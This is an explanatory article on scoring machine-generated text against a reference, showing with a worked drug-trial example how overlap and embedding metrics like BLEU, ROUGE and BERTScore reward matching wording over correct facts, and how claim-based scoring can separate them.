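# Scoring machine-generated text against a reference: separating writing style from factual agreement

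## What are the style and the content of a text, and what does a reference do?

In reference-based evaluation, a program compares a machine-written text (the candidate) with a model answer (the reference), usually written by a person, and returns a numerical score. Developers use these scores to choose between systems, decide which version of a model to keep, and publish results that other groups can compare with their own.

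In translation, the classic case, a human translator supplies the reference, and a score such as BLEU counts the word sequences that the candidate shares with it. Researchers also compare a model's summary with a person's, or its answer to a question with the expected answer. They also use references to test whether a model can write in a given person's voice. *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* (Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues) lists such personalisation among the uses of style measurement, and notes that researchers often check a generated text by comparing its style with that of the target. Researchers use automatic scores mostly because they cost less than human grading. *Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of systems that rewrite a sentence in another style while keeping its meaning, describes automatic scoring as economical and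 reproducible, and human grading as slow, expensive and hard to repeat.

A reference can set the standard for what the candidate should state and how it should sound. A translator's version does both. In question answering, only the content matters, so "Paris" and "It's Paris, of course" are equally right. When a model imitates a person, the two standards often come from different texts, such as old letters or posts for the voice and a set of notes for the facts. Rewriting tasks often have no written reference, so the original sentence serves as the standard for content.

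Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) point out in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* that a rewriting task may have many good solutions that do not resemble the reference. Some datasets reduce this problem by providing several references per item. For example, a widely used set of Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops has five. With more references, a wider range of wordings can score well, but each reference still combines facts and style.

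### Claims, and ways of making them

The content of a text is the set of claims it makes about its subject. Its style is how it makes those claims. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021) make the same distinction in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, using the witches' couplet from *Macbeth* as an example. The couplet's content is that something evil is coming, and its style lies in the rhyme, the odd rhythm and the unusual words. Linguists have a stricter test for whether two phrasings have the same content. The phrasings have the same referential meaning if they are true in exactly the same situations.

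Wegmann and colleagues give a modern example. A humorist posted that a graduate student, on a video call with his adviser from his own apartment, felt like the victim of a home invasion. The language model GPT-5.2, told to write like Wikipedia, rewrote this to describe the same event without the joke, saying that the student "experiences the interaction as an intrusion into his private living space".

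Style has several layers, and three of them recur in work on scoring:

- Lexical style is word choice. "TV" and "television" name the same object, and the longer form is the more formal.
- Syntactic style is sentence construction. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The plan was rejected by the committee" report one event in the active and the passive voice.
- Tone is attitude or formality. "Send me the data!" and "Could you please send me the data?" make the same request with different manners.

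*CoCoNUTS* (2025), a study of detecting machine-written peer reviews, has a similar scheme but places tone at the level of the whole text, alongside the order of arguments and the use of transitions. It also adds statistical habits that a writer may not notice, such as how often particular word sequences recur. These habits matter for imitation because a reader can recognise an author without being able to name the feature they recognised.

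Style is also relative. "How are you?" is more formal than "What's up?" but less formal than "I trust this message finds you well." Wegmann and colleagues therefore define a linguistic style as a set of distinctive patterns in the language of whatever is being studied, such as a person, a social group or a genre. In their definition, these patterns may correlate with meaning but should not mainly measure it.

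Factual agreement is the degree to which candidate and reference make the same claims, with none altered, added or missing. Pauli and colleagues deliberately built all three kinds of error into a test set. One source sentence describes the President of China having lunch with the Brazilian President, and the task was to make it more positive. In the faulty rewrite, the Chinese president "enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady", which has the right tone and keeps most of the words but changes the guest.

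### One reference and three candidates

For example, the reference "The trial enrolled 240 patients, and the drug cut deaths by 12%" contains two claims, one about the size of the trial and one about the effect of the drug.

| Candidate | Claims that match | Style |
|---|---|---|
| A: "They signed up 240 patients, and deaths fell 12% with the drug!" | Both | Different |
| B: "The trial enrolled 240 patients, and the drug raised deaths by 12%." | One; the other is reversed | Same |
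| C: "The survey covered 310 schools, and the scheme cut absences by 9%." | None | Same |

Candidate A changes all three layers of style: "signed up" replaces "enrolled", deaths become the subject of the second clause, and the exclamation mark adds excitement. A content score should rank A first, B well below it and C last. A scorer who considers a reversed finding worse than a missing one could rank B last instead, a policy choice that medical users might well make. A style score should rank B and C equal first, because both keep the reference's sober register and two-clause structure, and A last.

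A single number can't give both the content ranking and the style ranking. Suppose an ideal content score gives A, B and C the values 1, 0.5 and 0, and an ideal style score gives them 0, 1 and 1. The averages are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, so B ranks first even though it is the only candidate that states that the drug kills people. Overlap scores, which count shared words or characters, have the same problem because B differs from the reference by one word.

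### Two definitions of style

The contrast between claims and manner follows the linguistic definition of style. Much of the computing literature uses another definition, which Jin and colleagues call data-driven. Under this definition, content is whatever stays constant between two collections of text, and style is whatever varies. The standard example is the Yelp data, with low-rated reviews in one collection and high-rated reviews in the other, so the "style" that a system learns to change is the reviewer's opinion of the restaurant. One set of experiments also treated the type of cuisine as an attribute to switch, so that a man's favourable review of an Asian restaurant could become a woman's unfavourable review of an American one.

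Researchers had a practical reason for this. Neural networks need large collections to learn from, and reviews already come with star ratings, whereas the main English dataset for formality needed paid workers to rewrite about 50,000 informal sentences by hand. But automatic labels are less clear. Jin and colleagues report that for some of these collections, human annotators often could not decide or agree on which "style" a text belonged to.

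The choice of definition changes the verdict when scoring facts. If the two styles are defined by a collection of trial reports with good news and another with bad news, candidate B is a successful style transfer under the data-driven definition, because the trial, the patients and the 12% stay the same and only the sentiment changes. Under the linguistic definition, B makes a false claim. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs' *Text Style Transfer* (2022), an industry report, acknowledges that moving a sentence from positive to negative directly changes its meaning, but treats politeness as arguably separable. Only the linguistic definition suits a test of factual agreement, so when a paper reports that a system changed the style and preserved the content, the reader has to check which definition it uses.

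### Where the border blurs

Hedging is the hardest everyday case because it can change both style and content. "The drug may have cut deaths by 12%" has a more cautious tone than the reference, but it also claims less, because it remains true if the drug did nothing. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) draws on the linguist Ken Hyland's studies of research articles to argue that qualifiers such as "may", "suggests" and "is associated with" can define a claim. But Hyland also found that disciplines differ in how they express doubt and certainty, so some hedges only reflect the conventions of a field.

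Work on style transfer has often treated such changes as changes of style. Jin and colleagues open their survey with the difference between "This is true, isn't it?" and "This is definitely true." The Wiki Neutrality Corpus, a collection of about 180,000 sentence pairs from Wikipedia edits that made the tone more neutral, includes a change from "revealed" to "alleged". Cloudera Fast Forward Labs explain this edit by pointing out that "revealed" implies the scandal in the sentence was real. Replacing the verb therefore makes the tone more neutral and also withdraws a claim.

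Language models make the same kind of change without being asked. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how models shift the certainty of scientific and medical statements when rewriting them. One explanation it considers is that models learn how much hedging is usual in a genre and apply that amount regardless of how certain the source was. If so, imitating a genre's style can introduce factual errors.

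A workable rule is to count a hedge as content when it changes what would have to be true for the claim to hold, and as style when it does not. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) separates the strength of a claim from the evidence for it, and notes that confident wording does not by itself show that a claim is overstated. A reference-based score can check whether the candidate's claim is as strong as the reference's, but judging the quality of the trial requires other methods. Even candidate A could be faulted slightly under the hedging rule, since "deaths fell 12% with the drug" is a little looser about cause than "the drug cut deaths".

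Technical terms can reflect both style and content. Writing "myocardial infarction" for doctors and "heart attack" in a leaflet is a choice of vocabulary, and some datasets pair medical passages for professionals with versions for the public. But the term also indicates the topic, so a program that learns an author's style from essays on cardiology may learn little more than the author's subject.

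Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019), in *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, measured how much topic and style overlap in fiction and philosophy. They trained simple classifiers to tell whether a sentence came from a gothic novel, a philosophy book or pulp science fiction. The classifiers were right 86% of the time with almost all the words available, 80% with only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and 75% with those words replaced by grammatical labels. Either the content words or the rest of the sentence was nearly enough to identify the genre.

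Human readers relied on subject matter to judge genre. Gero and colleagues had a model rewrite sentences from one genre into another, then asked three doctoral students of English literature to name the genre of each result. The students picked the intended genre about 20% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. They said they had decided based on single words, taking any mention of space to mean science fiction. The researchers called this the "vampires in space" problem. The rewrites were clumsy, with fluency around 3 out of 5, and weak imitation may explain part of the result. But it hardly explains a score below chance, which suggests that the content words led readers to the wrong genre.

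### Can the two be separated at all?

Many specialists doubt that style can be separated from content. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, call separating an author's style from content a "possibly insurmountable problem". They know of no way to remove all the content from a document and keep its style, and doubt that one exists. Jin and colleagues add that a text's subject can determine its style, as when science fiction leads to flowery description, and that devices such as allusion depend on content words.

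Wegmann and colleagues collect objections from linguistics to separating style from content. Some scholars hold that any change of word or syntax alters meaning, and that only pronunciation can vary without doing so. Others say that two forms would not both exist unless they differed in meaning. The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert argues that a style ties an utterance to the social world and so carries a meaning of its own. For example, a listener may infer where a speaker is from when they say "goin'" instead of "going".

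These are strong arguments against perfect synonymy, but a scorer only has to check whether two sentences agree on the claims a reader would act on. A hospital checking a summary of a trial wants to know whether the death rate is right, and what "goin'" reveals about the speaker is not a claim about the trial. Wegmann and colleagues set out these objections but still consider it useful in practice to try to separate style from content, for example when checking whether a model's output is factually correct.

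One practical way to separate style from content is to test measures on texts where one of the two stays nearly constant. Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, leave the definition of style open and use parallel paraphrases, in which each sentence in one style is paired with a sentence in another style that means much the same thing. A measure that can tell the paired sentences apart must be responding to something other than topic. With content controlled this way, an experiment can estimate how well a measure separates style from content.

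### The basic tools of measurement

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred long, that a neural network produces for a text. The individual numbers usually mean nothing to a human reader, but the list's position relative to other texts' lists matters, because training moves some lists closer together and pushes others apart. A semantic embedding comes from training that brings together texts with similar meanings, and a style embedding comes from training that brings together texts with similar styles, most often texts by the same author. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, a benchmark for style embeddings, caution that meaning and style "might not be fully disjoint" here either.

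Cosine similarity turns two embeddings into one score. For lists u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u as an arrow in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) score 1, for instance, because only direction counts. A high cosine means "alike in whatever the training rewarded", so the same formula can serve as a content score or a style score depending on the network behind it.

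A judge model is a language model instructed to grade text. Pauli and colleagues gave Llama 3 a source sentence, the desired style and a rewrite, and asked it to rate on a five-point scale how well the rewrite preserved the content. A judge needs no training examples for each new style and, unlike a plain similarity score, can account for the requested change. However, its ratings depend on the prompt and on the model's biases.

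Researchers usually validate a score by its correlation with human ratings. Several people rate a set of candidates, the researcher averages their ratings, and a coefficient such as Pearson's r measures how closely the score rises and falls with those averages. A coefficient of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation, 0 means no such relation, and −1 means a perfect reverse one. The result depends heavily on the candidates in the set. In one collection of simplified sentences that Pauli and colleagues examined, human ratings for style and for content correlated at 0.71, because good rewrites tended to be good in every respect. On that data, a score that responded only to style would appear to track content. In a collection of sentiment rewrites, the correlation between style and content ratings was −0.34, so the same score would have tended to fall as content ratings rose.

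## Why do word-overlap and embedding scores mix wording with facts?

A change of style and a change of fact affect word-overlap scores in the same way because both replace some words with others. Embedding scores give partial credit for related words, which helps a candidate that uses synonyms. But related words include opposites, such as "cut" and "raised", so a sentence that reverses a finding can still score close to a perfect match.

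### Counting shared words

Researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation, and ROUGE in 2004 to score summaries. Both count n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. ROUGE-N divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in each text, then combines the two fractions:

recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the candidate

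ROUGE-N = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

BLEU relies on precision and combines four lengths of n-gram:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

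Here pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Clipping limits the credit for a repeated word to the number of times the reference contains it, so a candidate can't score well by repeating "the". BP is a brevity penalty, which lowers the scores of short candidates because very short ones can easily reach high precision. It equals 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate's length c is less than the reference's length r.

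In the running example, these formulas score a false candidate above a true one. The reference is "The trial enrolled 240 patients, and the drug cut deaths by 12%". Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the reference and all three candidates have 12 words each, so each candidate's precision, recall and ROUGE-1 are equal to one another. Candidate A, which is true but chatty, shares seven words with the reference. Candidate B, in which the drug "raised" deaths, shares eleven. Candidate C, which is about schools, shares five ("the" twice, "and", "cut" and "by").

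| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true, different style | 7/12 = 0.58 | 3/11 = 0.27 | 5/12 = 0.42 | 0 |
| B: false, same style | 11/12 = 0.92 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 11/12 = 0.92 | 0.73 |
| C: unrelated, same style | 5/12 = 0.42 | 1/11 = 0.09 | 5/12 = 0.42 | 0 |

Candidate B, which is false, gets the highest score on every metric. ROUGE-L and BLEU also fail to separate A, the true account of the trial, from C, a sentence about school absences. C scores 0.42 only because it shares a sentence frame with the reference. BLEU gives A and C zero because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. In practice, BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, where zeros are rare, and many programs add a small constant when scoring single sentences. Neither adjustment corrects B's high score, because its one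 wrong verb lowers the score only slightly.

Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) review automatic scores in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* and consider overlap counts most useful for short outputs or texts that must match the reference closely. A later overlap score, METEOR, also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word. That could raise A's score if the synonym list pairs "enrolled" with "signed up", but it wouldn't lower B's.

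### Matching each word by meaning

BERTScore, published in 2020, replaces exact matches with cosine similarity between the embeddings of individual words. It works in four steps:

1. A program splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The neural network BERT produces an embedding for each token, which depends partly on the surrounding words.
3. For each reference token, the program computes the cosine with every candidate token and keeps the highest value.
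4. The program averages these best values to get recall, repeats the search from the candidate's side to get precision, and combines the two as ROUGE does.

For a reference with token embeddings r₁ to rₘ and a candidate with c₁ to cₙ, the averages are

recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

precision = (1/n) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

Some versions give rare words more weight in the average.

Because recall is averaged over the reference's m tokens, one factual error lowers it only slightly. If a single token's best match falls from 1 to x, recall falls by (1 − x)/m. Suppose that exact matches score 1 and substituted words score 0.7. Candidate B has one substitution among 12 words, so its recall is 0.975. Candidate A lacks exact matches for five of the reference's words, so its recall is 0.875. Real values differ because a word's embedding depends on its context, but averaging still favours the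 text with fewer changed words.

Negation can lower the score even less. If the candidate inserts "not" into an otherwise identical sentence, every reference word still has a match, so recall stays near 1. The extra word counts only toward precision, as one term in the average.

Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026), in *FactSim*, compared seven short sentences with the reference "The car is fast":

| Candidate | Agrees with reference? | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
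|---|---|---|---|
| The car is quick | Yes | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| The car is not slow | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| The car is pretty fast around the corners | Yes | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| The car is slow | No | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| The car is not fast | No | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| The car is sluggish | No | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| The car is pretty slow around the corners | No | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Some of these labels are debatable, since a car that is "not slow" may be only average. The clearest comparison is between "quick" and "slow", where the false sentence scores 0.01 higher. Replacing "slow" with "sluggish" barely changes the claim but lowers BERTScore by 0.18. In this small example, the choice between near-synonyms affected the score far more than whether the sentence was true.

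A larger test, in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026), used news articles with one-sentence summaries. For each article, a language model wrote a distractor, a text with many overlapping words that did not summarise the article. BERTScore was at least as high for the distractor as for the genuine summary in 64% of cases. The same was true of BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to a text, in 20% of cases. This difference suggests that the severity of the problem depends partly on the formula, even among scores that use neural networks.

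### Small and large numerical errors

Numbers offer a cleaner test than adjectives because the size of an error is known. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) built a test set by changing the numbers in real sentences from financial news, company filings and social media. In one example, BERTScore gave 0.9639 to the pair "Revenue increased by 3.56%" and "Revenue increased by 4%", which differ by less than half a percentage point. It gave a higher score, 0.9764, to the pair with 4% and 40%, a tenfold difference.

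The way BERT splits numbers helps explain this. It splits "3.56" into three tokens ("3", "." and "56") but keeps "4" and "40" as one token each. The sentences with 4% and 40% therefore line up token for token, while the sentence with 3.56% has extra tokens to match. Huang and colleagues add that "4" and "40" look alike, so the search for the best match readily pairs them. Writing a figure to two decimal places mainly changes its presentation, but it affected the score more than the size of the increase did.

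The example is not typical. BERTScore does respond to the size of a numerical error when the rest of the sentence stays the same. Huang and colleagues made up to nine altered versions of each original sentence and checked whether the version with the number closest to the original scored higher than the one with the number furthest from it. It did in 92% of cases when the changes were random, and in 83% when they followed rules such as shifting a date or adding a decimal.

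Results were much worse when comparing different sentences. The researchers took two sentences, changed a number in each, and checked whether the sentence with the smaller change scored higher against its original. Accuracy was 67% with random changes and 48% with rule-based ones, where guessing would give 50%. Using FinBERT, a version of BERT trained further on financial documents, made almost no difference. Candidates from different systems share a reference but differ in wording, so a real evaluation falls between the same-sentence and different-sentence tests.

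The cross-sentence test is also partly unfair to BERTScore. It measures errors as absolute differences, so a change of 10 counts the same in a share price as in a much larger amount. Some of the rules can also change how a quantity is written without changing its value, as when "110 million" becomes "0.11 billion". The near-chance result is therefore weaker evidence than the results within single sentences.

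### One embedding for a whole text

Many evaluations skip word-by-word matching and compute a single embedding for each text, by averaging the token embeddings or taking the last token's embedding. The score is the cosine between the two embeddings. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that the cosine depends on what the training rewarded, so a model trained to bring paraphrases together may not place a question near its correct long answer, which shares little of the question's wording.

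Facts play only a small role in how most embedding models are trained. The models learn about words from their contexts, and a word and its opposite appear in much the same contexts. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives this as the reason "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. Training that contrasts matching texts with random ones does not correct this, because the topic is usually enough to tell them apart.

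Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, use a line of algebra to show how wording can outweigh meaning. They study political opinions, but the reasoning applies to cosine scores in general. Take embeddings of length 1 for an original text a, a paraphrase p that agrees with it, and a near-copy n that disagrees. Suppose that some directions in the embedding space carry the opinion and the remaining directions carry everything else, such as wording and style. A dot product is a sum over directions, so the paraphrase's lead over the near-copy splits into two parts:

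cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ(opinion) + Δ(wording)

Cosine gives the differences in wording and opinion equal weight. In ordinary text the two often have the same sign, because people who agree also tend to use similar words, so the score appears to work. When a near-copy disagrees with the original, Δ(wording) is negative, and the wrong text scores higher whenever the gap in wording is larger than the gap in opinion. In one of their examples, the original says that something "should be legal" and that religion has "no place in politics". A copy that changes these to "illegal" and "a place" scored 0.87, while a paraphrase that kept the opinion scored 0.82.

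On 875 such cases, four widely used embedding models picked the agreeing text 48%, 27%, 8% and 6% of the time. The same models were right 58% to 65% of the time on statements and votes from real online debates, where wording and opinion go together. When the researchers left the best model's embeddings unchanged and fitted a linear map to participants' votes on each topic, its accuracy on the hard cases rose to about 81%. The embeddings therefore already contained the opinion, but plain cosine similarity gave too much weight to everything else. Facts may be harder to recover than opinions, since reversing an opinion changes the point of the whole text, while a wrong date may change only one detail.

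Learned scores replace the fixed formula with a trained model. BLEURT, from 2020, uses a network that takes the reference and candidate together and outputs a single number. Its developers first trained it to predict values including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore for artificially altered sentences, and then to predict human ratings of translations. Because the network processes both texts at once, it can compare "cut" with "raised" directly, which is impossible once each text has become a separate embedding. But the network learns whatever predicts the ratings, so it can still rely on similar wording if good translations in the training data also resemble their references. Oliva and colleagues report that scores based on meaning generally agree with human raters better than overlap scores do, but can still mislead when a text has the reference's structure and the wrong facts.

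### A test that sets facts against wording

*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) introduces FOF-Bench, the most direct test of this conflict. Each of its 83,263 triplets has an original passage, a rewrite that should preserve its facts, and a near-copy with one fact altered. The original passages come from Wikipedia, physics and other scientific abstracts, biomedical abstracts, short everyday stories and logic exercises. A language model wrote the rewrites and near-copies. The alterations include swapped names, changed numbers, reversed causes and reordered events. In one triplet, the original describes particles moving outside a magnesium surface. The near-copy changes "magnesium" to "beryllium", while the rewrite keeps magnesium but uses a much wordier sentence.

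Adeola tested F2LLM-v2-80M, a small embedding model with 80 million parameters. On 8,327 held-out triplets, the model placed the altered copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. Average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992 for altered copies and 0.827 for faithful rewrites. A score that measured only similarity of wording and ignored the facts would give much the same result.

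Adeola then retrained the model on 66,610 other triplets, using contrastive training, which pulls chosen pairs of texts together and pushes others apart. For an original A with rewrite P, the training reduces

loss = −log [ exp(cos(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(A, D)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every text D in the comparison group, which contains the correct rewrite, the altered copy, and the rewrites and altered copies of other passages. The constant τ, set to 0.05, magnifies small differences in cosine. The loss is low only when the correct rewrite is closer to the original than every other text in the group, including the altered copy.

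The retrained model, FOF-80M, ranked the faithful rewrite first in 29.37% of test cases, up from 0.42%. The gap, meaning the rewrite's cosine minus the altered copy's, increased in 98.5% of triplets, and its average rose from −0.165 to +0.033. The average is positive even though the model ranked fewer than a third of triplets correctly, because a minority of large gaps can outweigh many small errors. The correctly ranked triplets must have had gaps of more than 0.11 on average.

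Other evidence supports training against errors on the same topic. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) tested embeddings for estimating how uncertain a model's answers are, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training against wrong answers to other questions raised the score from 0.679 to 0.705. Training against wrong answers to the same question raised it to 0.759, because the embedding model could no longer use the topic to tell which answers to separate.

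FOF-80M became worse at other tasks, including recognising entailment, where one sentence must be true if another is. For instance, "someone in an orange shirt is reaching up" entails "a person is reaching up", even though the second sentence leaves out the shirt. Adeola trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to separate entailment, contradiction and neither, and their accuracy fell from 71% to 53%. On news summaries, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and experts' ratings of factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

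Part of this decline occurs because FOF-80M was trained to look for the same facts in both texts, and a summary leaves most of the facts out. Experts gave full marks for consistency to one summary of an article about Chelsea's interest in the footballer Yoshinori Muto, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45. A low score for omission is reasonable if the definition of factual agreement counts missing claims. But that definition doesn't justify the rise from 0.41 to 0.89 in the similarity score of a summary about Liverpool that combined the right names with false claims about drug use.

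FOF-80M also raised cosine values in general. On a separate collection of texts rewritten in several styles, average similarity between versions of the same text rose from 0.79 to 0.96. But average similarity between contradictory sentences in the entailment test also rose, from 0.30 to 0.80, and accuracy at finding all the versions of a given text among many others fell from 98.8% to 88.4%. A higher cosine between two styles is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to ignore style.

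### How the design affects the result

Faithful rewrites in FOF-Bench average 574 words, nearly five times the 116-word average of the originals and altered copies. Adeola found that the original model's gap in favour of the altered copy was 0.12 in the quarter of cases with the least expansion and 0.22 in the quarter with the most. Length clearly made the failure worse, but the model still strongly favoured altered copies when the rewrites were relatively short. Many of those shorter rewrites were two or three times the length of the original, so the test can't show what would happen at equal length. After retraining, the gap was almost unrelated to the amount of expansion.

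Some rewrites also add claims. In one story, the writer's sister-in-law "loves Bubble Witch" and received birthday greetings in French and German. The rewrite adds that Bubble Witch is a "popular mobile game" and that she was "pleasantly surprised" by the greetings. The altered copy changes only the game, to Candy Crush, so both versions depart from the original's claims. No person checked the triplets for such errors, which are likely when a model is asked to stretch a passage to several times its length. The 99.58% figure therefore partly reflects a preference for short, exact copies over padded and occasionally inaccurate ones.

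Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled version of the test in *Sentence Smith*. They converted each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one part of the graph, and generated a new sentence from it. Two people checked 200 of the new sentences and found that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. Across 29 embedding models, the altered sentence scored at least as close to the original as a paraphrase did in 31% of cases when the change was an antonym, 29% when it was a negation, and 21% when two participants swapped roles. These error rates are high for a measure of factual agreement, but far below the earlier 99.58%.

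Their results also show that accuracy depends on how the paraphrase is worded. In one collection, paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, and the best model scored 0.95 out of 1 on a combined measure of accuracy. In a collection with more varied paraphrases, the same model scored 0.80 and the weakest scored 0.34. A system that restates facts in its own style is therefore more likely to be marked down than one that stays close to the reference, even when both are correct.

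### Larger embedding models

Adeola compared FOF-80M only with the small model it came from, so FOF-Bench does not show how larger models would do. Rizwan and colleagues tested two embedding models, with about 8 billion and 12 billion parameters, on similar triplets. When the altered text named a different person or place, both models chose the true paraphrase almost every time. They struggled when it changed a property, such as "open pizza boxes" becoming "closed pizza boxes", or a relation, such as a motorcycle being parked outside a building instead of inside it.

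Size probably explains some of the difference from the FOF-Bench result, and text length may explain some too. A changed name can be a third of a six-word prompt, while a changed metal is one word in a scientific abstract. Adeola used the last token's embedding partly because averaging might dilute a small factual change. But Rizwan and colleagues found that in general-purpose language models, averaged embeddings usually separated paraphrases from distractors better, so the best way to form the embedding remains uncertain.

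Results on negation are more encouraging for newer embedding models. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) used a three-way test with negations, antonyms and combinations of the two. Older models averaged 33.3%, the same as guessing, and newer ones averaged 58.6%, with larger models doing better. *PTEB* (2025) reworded the texts in standard embedding tests while keeping their meaning. Average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets, but some smaller models held up well compared with models of 8 billion parameters.

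Embedding models of all sizes have difficulty with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could match questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with the correct one of two answers, one saying an investor owns 20% and the other 5%. Average accuracy was 54%, against 50% for guessing. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and smaller, older designs averaged 51%. The test is harder than checking a candidate against a reference, because the model must recognize that 20 is more than 15 rather than just look for the same number. The results still suggest that cosine similarity is a poor way to check the 12% in the drug trial, even with a large model.

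### The reference has a style too

Translation researchers noticed early that a reference's style affects the scores. Human translators often stay close to the structure of the source text, which produces a literal style called translationese. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) argued that references in this style give higher overlap scores to literal machine translations than to more natural ones. A system could therefore score higher by imitating this style.

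The proposed remedy was to have people paraphrase the reference translations as much as possible. Minor changes to the references had little effect on the scores. But the more freely someone rewrites a reference, the more likely they are to change what it claims.

Summaries have the same problem. Anghinoni and Sanchez examined three human-written reference summaries of reviews for a pair of children's tights. They judged that, under both ROUGE and BERTScore, the references' wording favoured systems that copy phrases from the reviews over systems that write new sentences. The references also left out some points that several reviewers had made, so a candidate that included those points would lose precision. Oliva and colleagues describe a study of news summaries in which replacing the references with ones by freelance writers made ROUGE-L agree more closely with human ratings of faithfulness.

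The drug trial example shows how a reference's style can decide the result. Suppose the chatty sentence, candidate A, becomes the reference: "They signed up 240 patients, and deaths fell 12% with the drug!" The original formal sentence then gets a ROUGE-1 score of 7/12, or 0.58. The false candidate B gets the same score, because "cut" and "raised" are both missing from the new reference. A false sentence in the chatty style, "They signed up 240 patients, and deaths rose 12% with the drug!", gets 0.92.

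Using both sentences as references would help a true candidate in either style, because a candidate's score is usually taken from the reference it matches best. But it would not lower the score of a false near-copy. Candidate B would still get 0.92 because it resembles the formal reference, and the false chatty candidate would get the same score because it resembles the other reference.

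## How can agreement on facts be scored when the wording differs?

A program can avoid favouring candidate B for its wording by comparing claims instead of words. It can split both texts into single claims and match them, test whether each text implies the other, or use each text to answer the same questions and compare the answers. All three methods rely on language models to process the texts, so wording can still affect the result.

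### Counting matching claims

The claim method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the reference into short sentences that each make one claim.
2. The same model splits the candidate.
3. A checker, usually another language model, decides whether the reference supports each of the candidate's claims.
4. The checker decides whether the candidate supports each of the reference's claims.

The results give two fractions:

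claim precision = candidate claims that the reference supports / all candidate claims

claim recall = reference claims that the candidate supports / all reference claims

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses these fractions to test whether a model can write a text that contains a given list of claims and no others. It combines them into one F1 score, using the same formula as ROUGE. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports recall and precision separately for long answers, because an answer can state only accurate facts and still leave out the important ones.

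In the running example, the reference contains two claims: the trial enrolled 240 patients, and the drug cut deaths by 12%. Candidate A supports both claims, B supports one and C supports neither, so claim recall is 2/2, 1/2 and 0/2. Each candidate also makes two claims, so precision equals recall. This is the ranking a content score should give, and A's exclamation mark and informal verb don't affect it. However, A's score depends on the checker accepting "deaths fell 12% with the drug" as support for "the drug cut deaths by 12%". A checker that required an explicit causal statement would give A 1/2, the same as B.

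Several claims in the candidate can together support a reference claim that none of them supports alone. *LongRecall* (2025) counts a reference claim as covered if any group of candidate claims implies it. Suppose a candidate reports that 50 of the 120 untreated patients died and that 44 of the 120 treated patients died. Together, these two claims imply a 12% fall in deaths. A checker can't try every group in a long text, because the number of possible groups doubles with each extra claim.

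### Separate counts for omissions and contradictions

Precision and recall don't show whether an unmatched claim is false or just absent from the other text. Two more candidates illustrate the problem, D ("The trial enrolled 240 patients") and E ("The trial enrolled 240 patients and ran at six hospitals").

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both claims, reworded | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 | 0 |
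| B: the drug raised deaths | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C: a survey of schools | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0 | 0 |
| D: leaves out the deaths | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| E: leaves out the deaths, adds the hospitals | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |

B and E have the same precision, recall and F1, but B reverses the result, while E only omits it and adds a detail that may well be true. To separate them, the checker must label each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

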